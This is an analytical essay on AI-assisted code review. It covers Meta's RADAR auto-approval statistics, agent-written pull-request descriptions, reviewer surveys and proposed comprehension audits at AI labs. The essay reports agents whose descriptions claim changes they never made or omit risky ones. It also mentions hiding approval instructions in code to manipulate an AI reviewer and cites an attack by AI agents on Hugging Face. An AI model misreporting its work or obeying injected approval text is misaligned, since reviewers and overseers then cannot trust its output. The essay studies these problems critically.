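An automated diff that passes the AI review lands after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. A human author can land a passing diff immediately, but a colleague reviews it afterwards unless it meets stricter criteria that allow RADAR to waive that review. The author can always ask for an ordinary human review instead.

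Adams and colleagues also list a final stage of deterministic validation, meaning checks with fixed rules and no AI judgment, but they barely describe it. The clearest example is a check that automated test results are in an allowed state, which comes near the start for human-written diffs.

### Half a million diffs

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs and landed 331,720 of them, or 62%, when the paper was written. On its busiest day it reviewed about 25,000. The diffs it landed were reverted a third as often as other diffs and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often.

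Adams and colleagues calculated the revert and incident rates out of all the diffs that RADAR reviewed, including the 203,570 that it did not land. Some of those probably landed after a human review, but others may never have landed, and a diff that never lands cannot cause an incident or need reverting. In the extreme case where none of them landed, and the comparison group contained only landed diffs, the revert rate per landed diff would be about 54% of the rate for other diffs instead of 33%, and the incident rate would be about 1/31 instead of 1/50. The difference would still be large for incidents, but more modest for reverts.

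The paper also does not break down the half million diffs by source. RACER landed only about 3,000 a week, and RADAR reviewed about eight times that many on its busiest day, so most must have come from people or codemods. If the total includes many deterministic codemods, the record consists largely of mechanical edits that no AI reviewer read.

### Safe changes or safe reviews

RADAR selects diffs that already look safe, so their incident rate should be low even if its reviews add nothing. Similarly, if a hospital sent its healthiest patients to a new ward, that ward would have a lower death rate than the others even if its doctors were no better.

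The 2024 results roughly indicate how large this effect could be. Depending on the model, the safer half of the diffs accounted for 11% to 15% of incidents, so its incident rate was between a sixth and an eighth of the riskier half's. Under the 2022 rule, people should have reviewed the diffs in both halves, so this lower rate comes from selection and not from a difference in review. The other checks also remove risky diffs, and a runbook that causes an incident drops out of the pool. Selection might explain the whole fiftyfold gap, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

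The gap is much smaller for reverts than for incidents, which also fits this explanation. Meta trained the risk score to predict incidents, so choosing diffs by that score should reduce incidents more than reverts.

Still, the low incident rate is good evidence for the narrower claim that Meta lost little by not having people review these diffs. Suppose, as an invented example, that one in 200 other diffs caused an incident. Then one in 10,000 of RADAR's diffs would have caused one, or about 54 in all. Even perfect human reviewers could have prevented only those 54. At ten minutes a diff, they would have spent about 89,000 hours, or roughly 1,700 hours per incident prevented.

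Adams and colleagues add in an ambiguous footnote that experts examined every incident. They seem to mean that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. If so, this supports the case for RADAR, although the company that built the system made that judgment afterwards.

Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not cover slower harm, such as code that becomes harder to maintain. They also say a network analysis shows that RADAR has not yet reduced the company's shared knowledge much, but they report no results from it.

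Meta could test the safety claim properly by sending human reviewers a random sample of the diffs that pass every check, without revealing that RADAR had passed them. It may already have similar data, because people review some human-written diffs after landing and can reject automated diffs during the delay. Meta could count how often each process found a real fault, but the paper reports neither number.

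### Loosening the threshold

Adams and colleagues say that they relaxed the risk threshold from P25 to P50 without making the system less safe. They give the approval rate after the change, 60.31%, but not the rate before it, so the gain is unknown. The revert and incident rates cover all 535,000 diffs, including any from before the change, so an increase in incidents afterwards might not show.

The paper also reports that 26.31% of diffs passed verification, the stage for human-written diffs. By default, only the safest 5% of diffs qualify at this stage (a threshold of P5), so 26% of all diffs could not have passed under the default. Either many organizations had loosened the threshold, or the rate covers only diffs that had already passed earlier checks. Another company could copy RADAR's sequence of checks from the paper, but it would have to choose its own thresholds.

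### A 330% reduction

Adams and colleagues also report that RADAR reduced the median time from publishing a diff to closing it "by over 330%" compared with human-reviewed diffs. A time cannot fall by more than 100%, and they do not publish the times or explain the calculation.

The figure is probably a ratio expressed as a percentage. DX's newsletter article *What are code reviews even for* takes it to mean that diffs closed 3.3 times faster, which would cut the time to close by about 70%. It could also mean that human-reviewed diffs took 330% longer than RADAR's, or 4.3 times as long, which would make the cut about 77%. A diff that used to take 24 hours would take about 7.3 hours on the first reading and 5.6 on the second.

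The paper also reports that the median time diffs spent waiting for and undergoing review fell by 35%. This is possible, but hard to reconcile with either reading. If review took 18 of the 24 hours, a 35% cut would leave 11.7 hours of review, which is longer than the whole process supposedly took. The two figures can agree if review made up less than half of the total time, and the medians for each stage do not have to add up to the median for the whole process.

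The comparison also has the same selection problem as the incident rate. A diff that deletes an unused function would probably have closed sooner than the average diff even with a human reviewer.

### Risk routing outside Meta

RADAR excludes open-source code, but the maintainers of PyTorch, a widely used open-source machine learning library, have adopted the idea. In May, PyTorch (2026) announced a plan to build an open version and said it would consider merging unreviewed code if people had reviewed the program that verifies it. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that the resulting system, GreenLight, lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from PyTorch's own maintainers.

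The Claude Code team uses a classifier to decide whether a pull request needs zero, one or two human approvals, and some parts of the code always need a human reviewer. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) reports that merged pull requests more than doubled between June and September, while the share of reverts fell by more than 40%. Those are the team's own figures. If merges exactly doubled and the share of reverts fell by exactly 40%, there would still be 20% more reverts. The team also counts the time people spend fixing what bad code breaks as part of the burden of review, which is a better measure than reading time alone.

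At the web company Vercel, AI approval replaced human reviews that were often superficial. Vercel's *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* reports that people had approved over half of the pull requests without a comment and 18% in under five minutes. If many of those reviewers had not really read the code, Vercel lost less protection than the 58% suggests, and also saved less reviewing time.

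### Routing by effort

A team could instead route changes by how much work they are likely to cause reviewers. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used 33,707 agent pull requests from the public AIDev dataset and classed the 20% with the most reviews and comments as high-effort. Its model predicts which pull requests will be high-effort from facts available at the start, such as the number of changed lines and the types of file.

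The model had an AUC of 0.96, meaning a 96% chance of ranking a randomly chosen high-effort pull request above a randomly chosen one that was not high-effort. Random guessing would score 0.5. Its AUC fell to 0.83 on projects it had not seen before. A model that used only the size of the change fell further, from 0.93 to 0.65, so the other features help most on unfamiliar projects.

If maintainers reviewed only the 20% of pull requests with the highest predicted effort, they would cover 69% of the high-effort ones. For example, with 200 high-effort pull requests out of 1,000, they would review 138 of those and miss 62 among the 800 they skipped. Some of the missed pull requests were small changes that looked safe but stalled when the agent could not deal with subjective feedback.

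Effort is a poor substitute for risk, however. The model learned from the attention that pull requests received, not from the harm they did. In the data, 28.3% of pull requests merged almost immediately, defined as within a minute. Few people can have read them that quickly, but they count as low-effort whether or not they were sound. A one-line change that lets any customer see another's invoices might attract no comments, while a harmless restructuring of 600 lines could attract 20, so routing by effort would send the reviewer the restructuring instead of the one-line change.

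Effort is also harder to predict than the 0.96 suggests. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (Pansuriya, Ghorbani et al., 2026) used the same dataset, along with human-written pull requests, to predict the number of comments and the time to merge. Its models explained only 20% of the variation in comments and 12% of the variation in merge time. Picking out the most discussed fifth is easier than predicting exact numbers, which probably accounts for much of the difference. Waiting times also depend on things outside the diff, such as whether the reviewer is on holiday.

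Pansuriya and colleagues' models for predicting whether a project would accept a pull request scored 0.958 out of 1 on F1, which combines precision and recall. Always guessing "accepted" scored 0.957, because projects accepted about 92% of the pull requests. The researchers recommend using such predictions as advice and leaving the decision to people.

A manager could still use predicted effort to spread heavy reviews across a team, or to ask an agent to divide a large change before anyone reads it. But deciding which changes need no human review requires a prediction of harm.

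### The case for ending human review

RADAR keeps human review for riskier changes, but *The End of Code Review* argues that routine work, including new features and bug fixes, should not need it. Monperrus gives two reasons why it makes little sense for people to review code that agents write. Reviewers cannot find the subtle errors in hundreds of plausible lines by reading them, so they approve what looks right. They also cannot keep up with agents, so the queue grows and they have even less time for each change.

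He also thinks human review of routine changes is no longer worth the time. Developers at large organizations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review. As agents catch more defects, fewer remain for a human reviewer to find, but the review takes just as long.

Experiments support the first reason, as reviewers in them found between a third and a half of the planted defects in changes of a few hundred lines. But "rubber-stamp" is too strong a term for human review in general, since reviewers at the firms Chen and Stratton studied asked for changes more often after the firms adopted coding agents.

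Monperrus's evidence that agents can replace reviewers is weaker. He relies partly on SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix bugs that have already been described, but reviewers have to find bugs themselves. He also calls agents' reviews "deterministic", but RADAR treats AI-generated codemods more strictly than mechanical ones because a language model's output varies.

Monperrus's cost argument is his most persuasive, and RADAR's record supports it for the simplest changes. The example with 54 incidents suggests that people would have to read for a very long time to prevent each one. They would need less time per incident for new features, where incidents are more common and a reviewer may know something about the business that the agent does not. Most of the changes that RADAR's AI reviewer treats as safe do not alter what the program does. RADAR's results therefore cannot justify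 ending review for the features and bug fixes on Monperrus's list.

Having people review only high-risk changes also raises a problem. If they cannot judge an agent's code by reading it, they will not find this easier when the code is complicated and mistakes are more serious. The best reply is that they would have more time for each change and would see real faults more often, which might keep them alert. Nobody has shown that this happens at Meta, and Adams and colleagues did not measure whether reviewers spent the time they saved on riskier diffs.

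### Shared blind spots

If an AI reviewer misses the same mistakes that an AI author makes, a second agent adds little protection. Suppose a change contains 100 defects and each of two agent reviewers misses 20% of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, about four defects get past both. If they miss exactly the same defects, 20 get through, as many as with one reviewer.

Monperrus accepts that this can happen. He recommends several independent reviewers, preferably based on different models, and specialized models for security. He also wants reviewing agents to abstain when they are unsure, because a language model may approve a change where a person with doubts would usually mention them. These measures are sensible, but different models may have learned from much the same public code, so a team should measure how much their mistakes overlap.

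RADAR has some protection because its checks work in different ways. A rule that blocks changes to financial code works even if every language model is wrong about the change. A runbook's record depends on what happened to its earlier diffs, not on a model's assessment of the next one. The risk score is less independent of the author, at least in the 2024 version that used a language model. That model read the diff's title and test plan as well as its code, and an agent may have written all three.

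An attacker could also exploit the reviewer directly by hiding instructions to approve the change in a comment or other text in the code. Monperrus admits that no defense fully solves this problem. The danger is greater for a public project, where strangers can submit code, than for Meta's internal diffs. GreenLight reduces the danger by handling only maintainers' pull requests, although a maintainer's agent might still copy hostile text from elsewhere.

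### Who answers for an automatic approval

If an automatically approved change causes an outage, the company has no approver to ask. Monperrus replies that companies can govern agents' reviews like any other automated check. He makes an exception for regulated code, and RADAR likewise excludes SOX code.

When a person writes a diff, RADAR leaves that person responsible for it. It requires authors to belong to an on-call rotation, so they are likely to know how to respond if something breaks. Similarly, on the Claude Code team, the author and the on-call engineer watch a change after release. Making someone responsible gives them a reason to get the change right, but it does not provide a second opinion.

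It is less clear who is responsible for an agent's diff. RACER has no on-call duty, and the person who wrote the runbook may never have seen the diff. People made their decisions earlier, when they approved the runbook, put it on the allowlist and chose the organization's risk threshold. Meta could hold those people responsible, which would be fairer than blaming a reviewer who had two minutes to look at the code. But the paper doesn't mention an owner who must answer for each runbook's mistakes. With 2,000 diffs a day coming from one runbook, the person who put it on the allowlist has more influence over the main code than any individual reviewer, and should have to show what they checked first.

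## Descriptions written by agents and checks by the author

A human reviewer usually starts with the change's description, which an agent has often written along with the code. A reviewer with 20 minutes for 2,000 lines may read nothing else in full, so it matters how often and in what ways these descriptions are wrong.

### Measuring the mismatch

In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) compared descriptions with code in 23,247 closed pull requests from AIDev, the dataset behind the habituation study. They scored each pull request from 0 to 1. Forty percent of the score depends on whether the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests, changed. Another 30% depends on whether the description's length suits the amount of changed code, and the last 30% on whether its wording fits the type of task, such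 as a bug fix.

The researchers counted any pull request that scored below 0.61 as seriously mismatched, and found 406, or 1.7% of the dataset. To set that threshold, two of them read 600 pull requests and judged whether each description matched the code. The reported accuracy figures imply that 42 of the 600 were clearly mismatched and that 23 of those scored below the threshold. If the score missed mismatches at the same rate in the full dataset, the true share would be between 4% and 5%. That estimate may be too high, because the researchers chose the 600 to cover the whole range of scores, not at random.

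The rate also varied by agent, from 8.7% for Copilot to 0.4% for Devin. The researchers counted partial mismatches as matches when calculating these rates.

The 432 mismatches sorted by type included partial cases. The most common type, at 45.4%, was the phantom change, where the description claims something the code does not do. In another 22.0%, the description left out significant changes, and in 18.8% it had placeholder or boilerplate text. Many of the 432 came from pull requests the score had flagged, so types the score detects poorly are probably more common than these shares suggest.

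A phantom change is fairly easy to catch. If the description lists new tests, the reviewer can look for them. An omission is harder to catch because the description gives the reviewer no reason to look for the missing part.

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* finds that agents' descriptions are generally close in meaning to their diffs. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) finds that agents describe individual commits better than people do, but that people are better at summarizing a whole pull request. The agents' weakness at summarizing matters most for large changes, where one description has to cover many commits.

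A description can have a high similarity score and still be incomplete, because leaving out one small edit among 40 files hardly changes the overall meaning. Gong and colleagues also tried a model that compares meaning, which flagged 60% of all the pull requests. In the hand-checked sample, only about 8% of the pull requests it flagged were real mismatches.

### Acceptance and merge time

Projects accepted 28.3% of the seriously mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the others. The association remained after Gong and colleagues adjusted for the size of the change, the type of task and the agent. They present it as a sign that unreliable descriptions undermine trust.

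Much of the gap comes from Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests. Projects merged eight of those. For the other four agents together, projects merged 62% of mismatched pull requests (107 of 172), compared with about 82% when the description matched. Phantom changes made up 74% of Copilot's mismatches, and the researchers advise users to check that the agent committed any code at all. Some of these pull requests were therefore probably failed attempts that described the intended work, and projects would not merge an empty change regardless of its description.

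The merge times need similar care. Mismatched pull requests took 55.8 hours to merge on average, compared with 16.0 for the others. But the paper's breakdown by agent covers only 112 of the 115 mismatched ones that merged. Those 112 averaged about 34 hours, so the other three must have averaged about five weeks. Gong and colleagues call the difference about 40 wasted hours per pull request. Most of that was probably waiting, since reviewers left slightly fewer comments on the mismatched ones.

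These results also provide little evidence about the most dangerous mismatches. If a reviewer misses an omission, the pull request merges promptly and looks like a success.

### A true description with something missing

Suppose the agent returns 240 changed lines in six files for the booking form that accepted 30 February. In its description, the agent accurately reports that the form now rejects impossible dates, that the date checks have moved to a shared file, and that 14 new tests cover leap years and the ends of months.

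The refund code also compares dates, and when the agent rewrote it to use the shared file, it changed "on or before the deadline" to "before the deadline". Guests who cancel on the last free day now lose their deposits. The existing refund tests still pass because they only cover cancellations a week early and a week late.

This description would probably get a high score under Gong and colleagues' method. It mentions tests, and the change does include test files. It also reads like a bug fix and is long enough for a 240-line change. The quick checks they suggest for reviewers would not help either, because the diff is not empty and the description is neither too short nor boilerplate. A reviewer guided by the description would find the new date check, read the 14 tests and approve the change.

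A reviewer can safely take claims to check from such a description, but has to get the full list of changes from the diff. Here the diff includes a refund file that the description doesn't mention, which is a good reason to open that file first.

### What a useful summary contains

A summary should state the purpose of the change, the behavior it alters, the risky files, the tests that ran and what nobody checked. The table lists these for the date fix.

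| Item | Entry for the date fix | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Stop the form accepting dates that do not exist | The developer's original request |
| Behavior changed | The form rejects impossible dates; guests who cancel on the deadline day now lose their deposits | A draft by an agent, which the author checks against the diff |
| Risky files | The refund rule, because it handles money | The diff, compared with the team's list of sensitive files |
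| Tests run | 212 passed and 3 skipped; the agent wrote 14 of them | The test log |
| Not checked | Cancellations on the deadline day; the form in a real browser | The author, with help from a coverage report |

Ordinary software can list the risky files and report the test results without relying on the agent's account. The test log is better evidence than a statement that all checks passed, particularly because GitHub counts a skipped check as a pass. The stated purpose of the change should come from the original request, because an agent that misunderstood the task will describe the wrong purpose.

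A coverage report, which lists the lines that ran during testing, can fill in part of the last row. But the tests for early and late cancellations ran the refund line, so the report would show it as covered. Only someone who thought about the deadline day would notice that no test used a cancellation on that day.

The entry on what behavior changed is the most valuable and the hardest to automate. A team could ask a second agent to describe the diff without seeing the first agent's description, and then compare the two. Sumner's reviewing agents on the Bun rewrite also did not see the author's reasoning. In the example, if the second description mentioned refunds, the comparison would show that the first had omitted them. Both agents could still overlook the same line, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than disagreement.

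### What reviewers want before they trust a change

Two papers from October, *Plausible Is Not Enough* and *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, report what reviewers ask for. Both have the same four authors and the same 239 respondents from 31 countries, so they appear to describe a single questionnaire. Agreement between them is therefore not independent confirmation.

One question asked which information, provided in advance, would be most useful for an efficient review.

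| Information provided in advance | Human-written changes | AI-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| Clear intent and constraints | 70.3% | 47.7% |
| A minimal reproduction of the problem, or tests written first | 45.2% | 37.7% |
| What AI generated and what a person edited | 11.7% | 35.6% |
| A statement that someone can explain and maintain the change | 16.3% | 33.9% |
| Smaller pull requests in stages | 40.2% | 33.5% |

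Intent remained the most popular choice for AI-written changes, though its share fell. Respondents had to pick two items, so the fall may only mean that the items about AI use and ownership took some of its votes. Just naming a future maintainer was much less popular, at 12.6%. Respondents apparently wanted someone to say "I can explain and maintain this change", which is a stronger commitment than being named.

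A clear description mostly affects whether a change gets reviewed. Before reviewing an AI-written pull request, 66.5% of respondents wanted passing tests and 56.9% wanted a clear description. The most common reason for postponing or skipping a review was a vague, generic description, which 64.9% cited.

Only 8.8% of respondents said that an explanation from the description or the person who had prompted the agent most often convinces them that they have checked an AI-written change enough. More than half (55.2%) named their own reasoning through the critical cases, and 23.8% named tests of the risky behavior. For human-written changes, those figures were 28.5% and 41.0%. "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code," one respondent wrote.

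Because an agent's tests can repeat its own misunderstandings, *Plausible Is Not Enough* suggests that review tools separate tests an agent generated from those whose expected results someone has checked independently. Passing tests are also weak evidence that restructured code behaves as before. When such a change passed its tests, 52.3% of respondents would probably accept it without further explanation from a person, but only 19.7% from an AI.

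A third of the 171 respondents who proposed a usable team rule also asked for evidence suited to the change. For a database change, one respondent wanted the database's plan for running the query, the size of the sample table and a note on how to undo the change. A specific request like this is more useful than a general demand for more tests, and a team can put it in the template that authors fill in.

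*Who Pays the Review Cost?* proposes a "stewardship trace", a record of what AI generated, what a person revised, which checks ran, which assumptions remain open and who will maintain the code. The trace overlaps with the summary in the table above but also records the human part of the work. It would help with the refund error only if the person filling it in had read the refund file.

These answers are opinions about hypothetical reviews. The questions about human-written changes always came first, and some of the wording about AI stressed the need for human explanation, so the answers may exaggerate the contrast between the two. Reviewers may also behave differently when they are busy.

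### Microsoft's reviewers and their remedies

In November, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reported a study at one large software company. The paper does not name the company, but three of its four authors work at Microsoft and refer to "our company". The researchers interviewed 24 developers, most of whom had heavy review loads, and then analyzed 2,590 responses to a survey in July and August, which had a 9% response rate.

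Respondents were 3.4 times as likely to agree as to disagree that keeping up with reviews was difficult. Of the respondents, 56% said it had become harder since people began writing code with AI, and 22% said it had become easier.

Newman and colleagues found that none of their four measures of AI use in code review was linked to less difficulty: whether people had used AI for review, how often they did, whether they had seen AI-generated comments on the changes they reviewed, and how often they saw them. People who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty, perhaps because those with the longest queues were the most likely to seek help.

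This does not show that AI review is useless. Of the respondents, 93% had seen a review bot comment on a change and 82% had used AI for review themselves, so there were few people without that experience to compare them with. Most also thought AI had made their own reviews better (78%) and faster (68%). Even if each review takes less time, the queue can still grow if the number of changes rises fast enough.

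In the survey, 47% of respondents said that descriptions lacked necessary context less often than before AI, while 20% said this happened more often. But 49% said they more often met authors who could not explain or justify a change, while 26% said they met them less often. Several interviewees added that agents' descriptions left out why the author had made a change. When one interviewee asked authors about a choice, they would answer, "AI just did this and I left it like that."

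Respondents chose the two remedies that had helped most, out of those they had tried or seen. Four of the five remedies chosen most often take effect before a reviewer opens the pull request.

| Remedy | Had used it or seen it used | Put it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Expect authors to review their own changes before submitting them | 41% | 27% |
| Tell reviewers the author's intent and decisions | 36% | 26% |
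| Write down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Have management encourage review | 27% | 16% |
| Require a change to be ready, for example with a passing build | 41% | 15% |
| Block changes above a certain size or complexity | 18% | 11% |
| Assign more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |

The order partly reflects which remedies people knew. Only 12% of respondents had experienced training or knowledge-sharing sessions, but 10% put these in their top two. If people chose only from remedies they knew, about five in six of those with this experience ranked it that highly. The difference between the first two remedies in the table is too small to matter.

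Newman and colleagues caution that remedies people call helpful may not improve reviews. The interview and survey findings also differed in places. Interviewees complained that authors increasingly ignored or mishandled their comments, but survey respondents said this happened less often than before AI. The interviewees were mostly senior people with heavy workloads, so they may have seen the worst cases.

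### Authors reading their own changes

The top remedy, having authors review their own changes, covers two activities, because in the survey this could be done "manually" or with a reusable AI prompt. One interviewee wanted authors to read their code carefully before asking for a colleague's time. Another, an engineering manager, has his team run its own review agent before submitting, and he later runs the same check to see whether they did. The agent may remove many simple faults, but the author can run it without learning what the change does.

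There is some evidence, from Kemerer and Paulk's developers and from Cisco's annotating authors, that people find defects by reading their own work. But those people had written the code, whereas someone who submits an agent's work may be reading it for the first time.

The developer does have the advantage of knowing what she asked for. In the refund example, she would have reason to wonder why a fix to the booking form had changed the refund rule. A colleague might assume she wanted the change.

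An author needs as much time to read her own change as the reviewer does. If a 1,200-line change takes three hours to read, the total rises to six unless the reviewer reads less, which is safe only if the author's reading catches a good share of the defects. The extra work may still limit the volume of changes, because a developer who has to spend three hours reading each large change cannot send colleagues five of them a day.

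Newman and colleagues recommend that authors put their changes through rounds of AI review before involving a colleague, but accept that this alone may not free reviewers to concentrate on design. They leave it to future work to test whether the remedies improve results. A company could test this by introducing manual self-review in some teams and AI self-review in others, leaving a third group unchanged, and comparing how many planted defects remain when each change reaches its reviewer.

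## A proposal to audit whether anyone understands the change

A company that asks authors to read their own changes has to take their word that they did. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits, which would test the authors' understanding, for the laboratories that build the most advanced AI and increasingly use AI to build it. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work, and the people responsible would have to explain it without help from AI. If they could not, work on it would stop.

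Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. It now counts 26% of its research and development as work that Claude "leads", meaning Claude completes most of a task while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all of that without understanding the result. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." If a flaw in such work affects how a model is trained, the laboratory may not notice, and correcting it can require retraining the model.

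### Choosing and examining a contribution

The auditors would examine a contribution, such as a completed experiment and its conclusions, a new dataset, or a change to the training method. One contribution may include many pull requests or hundreds of agent runs. The people who directed the work and accepted its results are accountable for all of it, however much AI did.

Ideally the auditors would be outside experts who spend months inside the laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised outside evaluators access similar to employees', but neither promise covers testing what the staff understand. The auditors would conduct a fixed number of audits. They would choose some contributions at random and others because they are important or there are warning signs, such as a team's output rising while its review comments fall.

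The auditors would then study the code, the experiments and the records of decisions without telling the contributors. If they found good evidence of understanding, or little risk, they could drop the audit and write a short screening report, which could not give anyone a failing result. They could not drop the audit for contributions selected under a random-sampling policy.

The contributors would learn of the audit only when the auditors scheduled the meeting, and the meeting would take place too soon afterward for them to fill gaps in their knowledge. It would last up to about 90 minutes and resemble a thesis defense. The contributors could use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyze it or answer questions, and they would have to say when an answer relied on something they had learned since finishing the work. Nobody would need to know everything, but each important aspect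 would need someone present who could answer questions about it adequately.

### Three tiers of understanding

| Tier | What it covers | What the contributors must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design, the behavior of the code, the process followed | Detailed answers, including edge cases and reasons for decisions |
| Familiarity | Key findings and the analysis of results | How they obtained the results and what anomalies came up |
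| Limited | The model's inner workings and the root causes of its behavior | No more than the field in general understands |

The limited tier addresses the objection that nobody can fully explain a modern AI model. A team can know what its data-filtering program does with an empty file without knowing why the trained model gives one answer rather than another.

The auditors would give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. One critical gap, or a pattern of poor understanding in an important part, would lead to a failure. Weaknesses in less important parts, or knowledge that left with a colleague, would lead to a conditional pass. For an important system, Bodkin and colleagues would give the people who take over a departed expert's work about two months to understand it.

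They illustrate the grading with two invented cases, which Claude drafted and they edited. In one, a team has built a program that tests many versions of a model and automatically passes the best one to other teams. Agents wrote about 70% of the code. The team's leader explains the design well and says that the ranking excludes any run that stops early. When the auditor asks to see this in the code, a colleague opens it and finds that the program instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. Nobody knows whether an unfinished run has ever won. The team fails the audit, even though every pull request had been reviewed and the automated checks had passed.

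In the other case, an engineer gets an odd test result, runs the test again and reports only the second result. The engineer's reasons for ignoring the first result are weak, but the team passes the audit because it knows what it did and what remains unexplained. The audit grades only understanding, and the auditors address poor judgment in their recommendations.

### After a failure

The contributors could request corrections to a draft of the report. If the final grade was a fail, they would have to stop developing the contribution, and the laboratory could not release anything that depended on it, even for internal use. An executive would be responsible for fixing the problems by a deadline. In the invented case, the team would have to find out whether an unfinished run had ever won, correct the scoring and then show the auditors that it understood the code. The restrictions would end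 once the auditors had verified this.

If the meeting did not take place within the time allowed, the same restrictions would apply until it did, so a team could not avoid them by being too busy to meet. The contributors or their managers could appeal to a review board, which might be a regulator, an accrediting body or an internal oversight team. The board would rely mainly on the record of the original meeting, because the team could study before a new meeting. The restrictions would stay in force during the appeal.

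A unit responsible for repeated failures, or for a failure in a critical system, would lose its permission to release anything. It would also have to withdraw the affected releases and add safeguards. If failures occurred across the whole laboratory, the laboratory would have to change its safety rules. Contributors would face no discipline, so they would have less reason to hide what they do not know.

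The laboratory's leaders would enforce the restrictions, while the auditors would only monitor compliance. Bodkin and colleagues accept that competition could lead laboratories to weaken the audits, and they eventually want a legal mandate and outside auditors whom the laboratory does not choose. Without those, the pause depends on the laboratory's leaders, who have the most to lose from a delayed release.

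### Human review in open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues offer evidence that human attention is already stretched, from a study of 2,135 GitHub repositories belonging to 224 organizations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024 with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. They counted a merged pull request as reviewed if a person other than its author had submitted at least one formal review within eight weeks of its opening. An approval without comment was enough, so the measure corresponds to He and colleagues' "human review of any kind". As Manji's records showed, an approval from a person's account may have come from an agent.

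They separated out 42 "fleet operators", accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in at least one quarter, and divided the remaining pull requests by whether they contained traces of AI use.

| Merged pull requests | Reviewed, early 2024 | Reviewed, June 2026 | June 2026, weighted by contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI use detected | 77–78% | 79% | 78% |
| AI use detected | None in this period | 71% | 78% |
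| Fleet operators | 44–55% | 20% | 44% |

The rate for pull requests without detected AI use stayed at roughly 80%. The rate for those with detected AI use was usually lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, though the monthly gap ranged from 1.4 to 17.9. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted each repository by its number of core contributors instead of its number of pull requests.

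An invented example shows how this can happen. A project with 50 contributors merges 100 AI pull requests and 900 others, and reviews 80% of each. A project with two contributors merges 100 of each kind and reviews 40% of each. Pooling the pull requests gives a review rate of 60% for AI ones and 76% for the others, although each project reviews both kinds at the same rate. Weighting each project's rate by its number of contributors gives about 78% for both.

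The weighted figures therefore suggest that in the projects where most contributors work, people review AI-written changes about as often as other changes. The pooled figures better indicate how much AI-written code gets merged without human review across all projects. The "no AI" group contains some AI-written code, because several tools leave no trace.

The fleet operators' rate fell from about 49% to 20%, but much of the fall comes from changes in which repositories were active. In the 332 repositories that were active in every quarter studied, the rate was 44% in June 2026. The researchers defined fleet operators by volume alone, so their low rate is not direct evidence about AI. But their share of merged pull requests grew from 4.7% to 15.2%. Across all three groups, the study's figures imply that the share of merged pull requests with a human review fell from about 76% to 68%.

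Comments fell more sharply. In early 2024, reviewers wrote 3.96 line-specific comments per thousand lines of reviewed code. By June 2026, they wrote 1.82 for pull requests without detected AI use and 1.44 for those with it. Bodkin and colleagues see this as a sign of reduced attention, but the average reviewed pull request also grew, from about 370 lines to 600 without detected AI use and 770 with it. Comments per pull request fell by roughly a quarter, from about 1.45 to 1.1 in both groups. The line counts include generated files, which reviewers wouldn't be expected to comment on.

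The researchers would use such figures only to decide which teams to look at, because neither a steady review rate nor a falling one is proof of whether anyone understood the code. Open-source projects may also differ from private work inside the laboratories.

### What 20 random audits can find

Suppose the people responsible for a laboratory's contributions poorly understand 10% of them. If auditors choose 20 contributions at random, the chance that all 20 are well understood is 0.9^20, or about 12%. The auditors therefore have about an 88% chance of finding at least one poorly understood contribution.

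| Share poorly understood | Chance that 20 audits find at least one | Audits needed for a 90% chance | Audits needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 88% | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 99.7% | 9 | 17 |

These numbers barely depend on how much the laboratory produces. Twenty audits work almost as well for 50,000 contributions as for 500, but the time it takes to read everything grows with every line. This is the best argument for sampling when agents write most of the code.

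Sampling can reveal a bad habit, but it misses most of the individual problems. If 50 of 500 contributions are poorly understood, 20 audits will find two of them on average and miss the other 48. A laboratory would still need to examine every change where a single mistake could be disastrous, and it would need something like Meta's risk score to identify those changes.

The 88% also assumes that an audit always recognizes poor understanding. If an audit recognizes it only half the time, the chance falls to 64%. The figure also depends on the auditors sampling from the whole laboratory. If all the poorly understood work belongs to one team out of ten, and the auditors visit only four teams, they have at most a 40% chance of finding any.

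Finding no problems in the audits is weaker evidence of understanding than it may seem. Even if 14% of contributions were poorly understood, 20 audits would miss all of them about one time in 20.

### The cost of an audit

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take two auditors about three months. The auditors would spend roughly 1,000 hours, and the laboratory's staff about 150, not counting onboarding the auditors and giving them access. The combined time is about 52 hours per audit.

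People reading 400 lines an hour would cover 460,000 lines in those 1,150 hours. Twelve developers working at the April 2026 rate of He and colleagues' company would produce that much in three months. At any large laboratory, sampling therefore takes much less time than reading everything, although auditors with the necessary expertise are scarce.

Having AI read everything can also be expensive. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, some millions of tokens (fragments of text) long. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI to analyze the evidence and still had doubts about whether the AI's account was right.

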